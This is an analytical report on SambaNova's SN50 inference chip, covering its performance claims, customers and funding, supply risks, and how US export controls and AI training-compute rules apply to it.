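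This balance is odd for a chip that SambaNova describes as built for decode, where memory speed usually sets the limit. Five times the SN40L's peak is about 3,200 trillion operations a second, so the SN50 must do some 1,700 operations for every byte it reads from HBM before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. Nvidia's B200 does roughly 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and reads about 8 terabytes a second, so its threshold is about 560. One B200 has as much memory bandwidth as four SN50s. On paper, the B200 is better equipped for decode, and the case for the SN50 depends on using its bandwidth more fully and combining more chips to serve one model.

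SambaNova rebuilt the network for that purpose. Inside a node of eight chips, each chip has a direct 800-gigabit Ethernet link to each of the other seven, and two further ports lead to switches that connect the nodes. Up to 256 chips can work on one model, compared with 16 for the SN40L. While a chip calculates with one piece of a model, it can fetch the next piece and exchange results with its neighbours. The new network addressed a weakness seen in the SN30, where spreading work over several machines had slowed training.

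In August 2026, SambaNova's chief architect Raghu Prabhakar presented a test of the new network at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers. The test split a large matrix multiplication across 8, 16 and 32 chips, and each time used at least 70% of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity. SambaNova's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) rightly calls this "a scoped kernel result". Matrix multiplication is the operation that suits the chip best, and arithmetic utilization is a poor measure of performance in decode, when most of the arithmetic units are idle, waiting for data from memory.

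For decode, the more useful measure is model bandwidth utilisation, the share of peak memory bandwidth used to read the model's parameters and its stored results for earlier tokens. For DeepSeek-R1, SambaNova's modelling projects 51% utilisation on 64 chips at 200 tokens a second per user, 44% on 128 chips at 300, and 45% on 256 chips at 500. Even if these projections prove accurate, four times as many chips would generate each user's answer only 2.5 times as fast, so the fastest service would be expensive unless the larger system also served many more users at once.

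### GPUs for prefill, RDUs for decode

In April 2026 SambaNova and Intel announced a design that assigns the two phases of inference to different machines. GPUs do prefill, RDUs do decode, and Intel's Xeon processors run the tools that an AI agent calls, such as a program that tests the agent's code.

The GPU reads the prompt and produces the key-value cache, the stored results that the model reuses for each new token. It sends the cache over the network to the RDUs, which generate the answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the cache takes up about a third of a megabyte per token at 16 bits, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens produces 3.3 gigabytes. One 400-gigabit link can send that in about 66 milliseconds. Each SN50 has its own link, so a rack can divide the load and shorten the delay if the GPUs can send fast enough. The delay is small for an answer that takes several seconds to generate.

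The arrangement lets SambaNova sell to companies that already own Nvidia hardware. In its July demonstration, the prefill ran on H200s, which are a GPU generation older than the B200. A cloud provider could keep its H200s in use while adding SN50 racks. 董's *英特尔背书，AI芯片新秀SambaNova估值或达百亿，四个月内暴涨五倍*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, describes a shift in the company's position from Nvidia's replacement to its partner.

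SambaNova still competes for decode, the larger part of inference work. Decode took up 75% to 97% of inference time in six model configurations that SambaNova analysed. The 97% figure came from a GPU with a single active request, which inflates decode's share because a GPU normally reads the parameters once for many users. But even if decode takes only half of the time, each SN50 rack replaces GPUs that the customer would otherwise have bought. Nvidia could offer its own specialised decode chip, since it has taken over Groq's technology. Customers can also use GPUs from other makers for prefill. *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads* (Peddie, 2026) describes a demonstration in November in which Intel's D-Series GPUs did the prefill for SN50s.

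### The claim of 895 tokens a second

SambaNova (2026) advertised the SN50 as five times faster than competing chips. The claim rests on the highest speeds for a single user of Llama 3.3 70B, which a footnote gives as 895 tokens a second on the SN50 and 184 on the B200. Both figures are for 8-bit numbers, with a prompt and an answer of about 1,000 tokens each.

The research firm SemiAnalysis measured the B200 using InferenceX, which Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) describe in *InferenceX v2* as a continuously updated open-source benchmark. The SN50 figure comes from SambaNova itself. The Next Platform, which printed the company's performance curves that month, described them as a model of how the SN50 would run the benchmark and could not tell how many chips they were based on. SambaNova had not yet shipped the chip and planned to do so in the second half of the year.

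The factor of five can't be read as an advantage per chip, because it compares the top speeds of two systems of unknown size. At 8 bits the model takes up 70 gigabytes, and reading it 895 times a second takes 62.7 terabytes a second. That is the full HBM bandwidth of 34 SN50s, or of about 70 at the utilisation SambaNova projects for DeepSeek-R1. A single rack of 16 could read the model at most 420 times a second. To reach 895 tokens a second, it would need speculative decoding that yields at least two tokens per reading, and probably four. The Next Platform says the Nvidia machine had 72 GPU sockets, but a model of this size can run on one or two of them.

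SambaNova calculated the "3X" in the same announcement differently, by comparing throughput per chip, the tokens that each chip produces for all users together. On Llama 3.3 70B, the SN50 and the B200 were level when each user received 33 tokens a second, but at 184 the SN50 had about 25 times the B200's throughput. The B200 can reach 184, its limit, only by serving very few users at once, while the SN50 would still be below its maximum speed. SambaNova then averaged its advantage over Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, "assuming a latency budget" that it did not state. A tighter budget raises the average by moving the comparison towards the B200's limit.

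The company presented this average as a threefold reduction in cost. That follows only if an SN50 costs as much to buy and run as a B200, and SambaNova had published no price. Liang has also said that the chips need a tenth of the power of Nvidia's GPUs. A 16-chip SN50 rack draws about 20 kilowatts and provides 29 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, while an eight-GPU B200 server draws at most about 14 kilowatts and provides 64 terabytes a second. The claim might hold near the B200's top speed, but it is hard to reconcile with these figures in general. The rack may also run slightly slower at 20 kilowatts, since The Next Platform reports that it can draw up to 30 kilowatts and that customers can cap it at 15 to 20 with a marginal reduction in performance.

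Tests on real SN50s followed in July, using a different model, MiniMax M2.7. SambaNova's *SN50 Runs the Fastest MiniMax Speeds in the World* (2026) describes a system with four H200s for prefill and 16 SN50s for decode. Artificial Analysis measured it at up to 850 tokens a second with short prompts and more than 450 with long ones. Mann (2026), in *Intel-backed AI chip startup SambaNova breathes new life into aging Nvidia GPUs*, reports 763 tokens a second for prompts of 10,000 tokens, several times the speed of providers using GPUs alone. Those providers may have chosen to serve more users at lower speeds, so comparing services can exaggerate the difference between the chips.

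SemiAnalysis then tested one rack in two configurations. With all 16 chips working on the same answers, it reached about 800 tokens a second. Split into two groups of eight that served separate users, it reached about 400. SambaNova's *SemiAnalysis Benchmarks SambaRack SN50 with Fast Inference on MiniMax M2.7* (2026) described the total output per chip in the split configuration as "starting to approach" the best of the B200. In that configuration, the SN50 produced less per chip than a B200 tuned for throughput, but it answered each user much faster.

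These results are good evidence that a single rack can decode very quickly. They don't confirm the figure of 895, because MiniMax M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only some of its parameters for each token, while Llama 3.3 70B uses all of them. At the end of July, SambaNova had not yet entered the SN50 in the official InferenceX, where outsiders could compare it with other chips across many settings.

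### Money and orders

The private equity firm Vista Equity Partners and Cambium Capital led the $350 million round of February 2026. On 8 July SambaNova (2026) announced the first $1 billion of another round, which General Atlantic led at a valuation of $11 billion including the new money.

A reported order from Vista helps explain the jump. According to 董, Vista announced plans in June for a cloud provider that would combine Intel processors, SambaNova's RDUs and Nvidia GPUs, and Liang said the arrangement came with $3.5 billion in revenue commitments. SambaNova's revenue was unknown, and neither the period nor the conditions of the commitment are public. As a shareholder, Vista benefits when SambaNova's order book grows, so its commitment is weaker evidence of demand than the same order from an unconnected buyer. The same caution applies to Intel and to SoftBank, which SambaNova named as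 the SN50's first customer.

JPMorganChase, which was not among the investors that SambaNova named in July, is the more persuasive case. The bank chose SN40 and SN50 systems to run inference on its own premises, where it can control its data. Its infrastructure chief, Darrin Alves, said the bank was "looking forward to testing" their speed and security, so it had committed to deploying the systems before it finished evaluating them. Neither company disclosed the number of chips.

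On 27 October SambaNova (2026) announced that Oracle's cloud division "plans to deploy" SN50 racks for AI laboratories. A week later SambaNova (2026) announced that the server maker Supermicro would develop SN50 racks to run beside Nvidia GPUs. Supermicro was "initially planning for 10,000" chips, enough for 625 racks, but Nexithon Technologies' *SambaNova and Supermicro Split Inference in Two* (2026) found no price, purchase commitment or shipping date. The Texas Advanced Computing Center's order is much smaller. In November SambaNova (2026) said the centre was tripling its existing installation and that a $5 million award from the US National Science Foundation was supporting the expansion of Sagebrush, an inference service for researchers across the country.

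It is unclear whether any customer has received an SN50. Artificial Analysis and SemiAnalysis both measured a working chip in July, and Intel and SambaNova demonstrated it again in November. SambaNova promised to deliver the chip in the second half of 2026, but its announcements up to November concern planned deployments and demonstrations, and no customer has publicly confirmed running it in regular service.

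## SambaNova's share of AI computing power and the rules that apply to it

Nvidia's share of the market for inference chips has grown even as investors put money into its rivals. 董 cites an estimate by The Information that it had risen to 74% by June 2026. SambaNova's share is probably very small, but outsiders cannot calculate it because the company does not publish its revenue. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists the designs that have achieved real deployment: Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, the in-house chips of Google and Amazon, Cerebras's wafer and Groq's processor. Reconfigurable dataflow appears only among the many designs under development. In February xpu.pub described SambaNova's customer traction as limited, though that was before the Vista and Oracle announcements.

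Cerebras and Groq, the start-ups closest to SambaNova, have both gained powerful partners. Cerebras went public in 2026 and runs models for OpenAI. According to Nexithon Technologies, Amazon's cloud division also pairs its own Trainium3 chips for prefill with Cerebras machines for decode. Nvidia has absorbed Groq and offers a Groq-derived rack to handle decode for its newest GPUs. SambaNova's plan to pair its decode chip with another company's GPUs therefore has two well-funded competitors, one of which also makes the GPUs. Supermicro, which is due to sell the SN50, also resells Nvidia's complete racks. Several of the largest potential customers, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, are designing their own inference chips.

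The largest published figure for the SN50 is Supermicro's initial plan for 10,000 chips. The CODEW's *Hardware Watch* (2026) describes the deal as a new sales channel, not a sign of demand. Even if Supermicro sells all 10,000, the total is modest compared with a single US export approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that Humain, a Saudi AI company, and G42, an Emirati one, could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. It is unclear from the wording whether that limit applies to each company or to both together.

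Each SN50 has a peak of 3,200 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them have a peak of 32 quintillion. If a GB300 only matches the B200, an earlier GPU of the same generation, 35,000 of them have a peak of about 158 quintillion, five times as much. The gap in memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode, is wider. The SN50s have a total of 18 petabytes a second, about one-fifteenth of the GB300s' 280. Both comparisons understate the gap if the department was counting GB300 boards, since each board carries two GPUs.

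Peake reports that Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips, and that OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD hardware. Supermicro's 10,000 SN50s would draw about 12.5 megawatts, or about 0.2% of either commitment. At this size, SambaNova adds little to the world's supply of AI computing power, though it could still matter to customers who need very fast answers.

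### One foundry and an ageing memory

SambaNova also depends on some of the same suppliers as Nvidia. SambaNova's *Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit (RDU) Chip* lists TSMC's 5-nanometre process for both the SN40 and the SN50. TSMC also makes Nvidia's GPUs, and the current ones use a process from the same family. Buying from SambaNova as well as Nvidia may help a customer with prices and waiting times, but an interruption to chip production in Taiwan would stop deliveries from both. When TSMC's capacity is short, SambaNova also has to compete for it with Nvidia, a far larger customer.

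董 says a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could limit SambaNova's growth and profits. Liang chose HBM2E to avoid that shortage, but its production is winding down, and the planned 10,000 chips alone need 640 terabytes of it. Customers can usually place a large final order before a memory product is discontinued, but to do so SambaNova would have to estimate several years of sales in advance and pay for the stock.

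Moving the SN50 to a newer type of memory would probably be slow. ServeTheHome notes that the chip consists of two logic dies of the maximum printable size plus its memory stacks, with no separate dies for input and output. The circuits that control the memory must therefore sit on the logic dies, so a new type of memory would require redesigning those dies, which are the most expensive part of the chip. The SN40 may have the same weakness. SambaNova's chip page lists HBM2E for it as well, although The Next Platform lists the newer HBM3.

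The cheaper DDR memory, which is the main thing that sets SambaNova apart from GPU makers, is exposed to the wider memory shortage that 董 describes. Customers can buy between 256 gigabytes and 2 terabytes of it per SN50, according to The Next Platform, so 10,000 chips would need between 2.6 and 20 petabytes. SambaNova's chip page now lists a maximum of 512 gigabytes, down from 2 terabytes in its February announcement. With 512 gigabytes per chip, a 16-chip rack holds 8 terabytes, still enough for several of the largest open-weight models.

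### Customers and backers abroad

Many of SambaNova's foreign customers sell or want "sovereign" AI. This usually means a service run inside a country by a local operator under local law, so that sensitive data stays there and a foreign cloud company cannot switch the service off. SoftBank already runs SambaCloud clusters for developers in the region and plans to install the SN50 in its Japanese data centres. SoftBank's data platform chief, Hironobu Tamba, said in Tech Monitor's *SambaNova introduces SN50 chip, secures $350m for expansion* that the chip would let the company offer AI services "on our own terms".

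SambaNova's *Announcements & News* lists three more sovereign services in October 2025, from Infercom in the European Union, Argyll in Britain and SCX in Australia. The company called each the first of its kind, with qualifications such as "renewable-powered" for Argyll and "ASIC-powered" (built on specialised chips) for SCX. These labels don't indicate how many chips the services use. A month later the French cloud company OVHcloud chose SambaNova for its inference service, AI Endpoints. This was a stronger endorsement because OVHcloud was an established provider with its own customers.

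In the Gulf, SambaNova supplies Saudi Aramco with hardware and software for developing language models, according to 董. First Data, another Saudi customer, also invested in the February 2026 round, so the caution about Vista's order also applies to First Data's purchases. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists the Qatar Investment Authority among the other investors, along with "&E", apparently the Emirati telecoms group e&, and Gulf Development, a Thai energy company.

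This hardware gives sovereign services some independence, though it protects a country's data better than its future supply of computing power. An operator that owns its racks and has downloaded an open-weight model can keep both running if relations with SambaNova or the US government break down, but it could not easily add racks or replace failed chips. It would also need SambaNova's compiler to support any new model with an unfamiliar design, and US licence rules cover software and technology related to advanced chips as well as the chips themselves. Choosing SambaNova over Nvidia does not reduce dependence on the US, because both companies are American.

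### The export test

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) simplified the main category for AI chips, 3A090, into two paragraphs. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the stricter one, 3A090.a. Nvidia's A100 is just above that threshold, with a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

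The SN40 performs 638 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 10,208, more than twice the threshold. The SN50's TPP is 25,600, more than five times the threshold. It performs 1,600 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 3,200 trillion at 8 bits, but the two speeds give the same TPP because the calculation multiplies speed by bit length. Both chips need a licence wherever the rules require one for 3A090.a.

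The US normally presumes that it will refuse licenses to export advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples and does not mention SambaNova, but its limits apply to any maker's chips.

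The SN40 meets both limits. The rule includes memory outside the chip's package, so the SN40's DDR counts along with its HBM, but their combined bandwidth is only about 2,000 gigabytes a second. The SN50 has similar bandwidth but exceeds the TPP limit by 22% because of arithmetic capacity that sits mostly idle during decode. This is an odd result for a decode chip, because the H200 qualifies for the lenient treatment even though it reads from memory about 2.6 times as fast as the SN50 and so is better equipped for decode.

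SambaNova could lower the score by disabling about a fifth of the chip's compute units, but that might not be enough. According to the notice's summary, the policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the US when the rule came out, and SambaNova announced the SN50 more than a month later. The amended regulation does not repeat that condition, but it requires the exporter to report how many units it has shipped to commercial customers in the US, and it caps exports to China and Macau at half of the US total, measured in TPP. Because the SN50 has barely begun to ship, its cap would be close to zero.

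Even SN40 sales to China would have to meet further conditions. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay US customers' orders or divert foundry capacity from them, and that the Chinese buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent US laboratory must also check every shipment, though it may test a sample. Only exports from the US qualify, so SambaNova could not send chips directly from Taiwan. These conditions would probably make small sales unattractive. None of the foreign customers described above is in China.

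### Gulf licences and the November 2026 rule

The Gulf rules matter more to SambaNova's existing business. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have long belonged to Country Group D:4, a US list based on concerns about missile technology. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restores earlier licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). New shipments of SN40s or SN50s to Aramco or First Data would therefore need a licence. The US has approved such licences for Humain and G42, on condition that the buyers meet security and reporting requirements. The Commerce Department expressed those approvals as, in effect, a number of Nvidia chips "or equivalent", but did not say whether the buyers could choose another make.

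The rule also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there might end up in China. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company can qualify for an exemption. Japan, Australia, Britain and France are not in the listed groups or among the five added countries, so ordinary sales to SoftBank, SCX, Argyll or OVHcloud should not need a licence because of their destination.

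Those customers do have to consider who uses their machines. The rule mainly aims to stop companies from getting round the controls by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in, or with parents in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Supermicro's first intended buyers are sovereign clouds and neoclouds, young companies that rent out AI hardware. Both serve many outside customers, so this part of the rule may affect SambaNova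 more than the list of countries does.

Another change requires the factories that make and package chips to presume that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a, and gives them fewer ways to rebut this when the designer lacks approved or authorised status. SambaNova's chips already belong in that category based on their specifications, so the presumption does not change their classification. A designer's status can still affect where its chips may go, because a notice in the Federal Register (2025) applied a worldwide licence requirement to chips covered by the presumption.

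### Training thresholds and chip verification

Export rules are based on a chip's peak performance, regardless of its purpose. Some AI laws instead count the operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ordinary inference does not count towards that total. A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion operations per token, so a provider could use 10²⁵ operations to generate about 71 trillion tokens without changing the model's legal status.

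A company that only serves finished models on SambaNova's chips adds nothing to those models' training compute totals. SambaNova describes GPUs as a strong fit for training and its own chips as built for decode. But developers also use inference to produce training material, for instance by having one model write examples for another, and fast decode suits this work well. The AI Act's preamble includes the generation of synthetic data in the training total, so operations on an SN50 would count if a developer used it for that purpose.

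Training directly on SN50s is a more remote possibility. At 16 bits, 10,000 of them can perform at most 16 quintillion operations a second. If they sustained a fifth of that, slightly better than the SN30's best result in training tests, they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 36 days. SambaNova would first need software that could train efficiently across thousands of chips, and training across multiple chips was already a weakness of the SN30 on a much smaller scale. Still, this potential for training is a reason a regulator might not want to exempt a chip simply because its maker sells it for inference.

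Compute governance, which uses AI chips to set and enforce rules on AI, also depends on checking what chips are and where they are. The laboratory tests in the January rule are one such check. They apply to every make of chip but may be harder to carry out on a dataflow chip. In SambaNova's own matrix multiplication test, the SN50 reached at least 70% of its peak performance. A laboratory that measured exactly 70% and mistook it for the maximum would calculate a TPP of 17,920 and wrongly place the chip below the limit for China. TPP is based on theoretical peak performance, so the laboratory would need to know the number of compute units, how much each can do per clock cycle and the clock speed.

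Location checks raise a similar problem. In one common proposal, a chip holds a secret key and uses it to answer a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. The method would work for an RDU as well as a GPU, but each manufacturer has to build the key and the software into its own products, so a scheme that relied on Nvidia's tools would not cover SambaNova's chips.

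SambaNova's racks would also be harder to spot from the outside. Nexithon Technologies says one of Nvidia's large liquid-cooled racks draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, while an SN50 rack averages 20 kilowatts and needs only air cooling. Anyone searching for unusual power connections or cooling plants could more easily overlook a few dozen SN50 racks in an ordinary data centre, so sales records and the operator's own reports are more dependable evidence.
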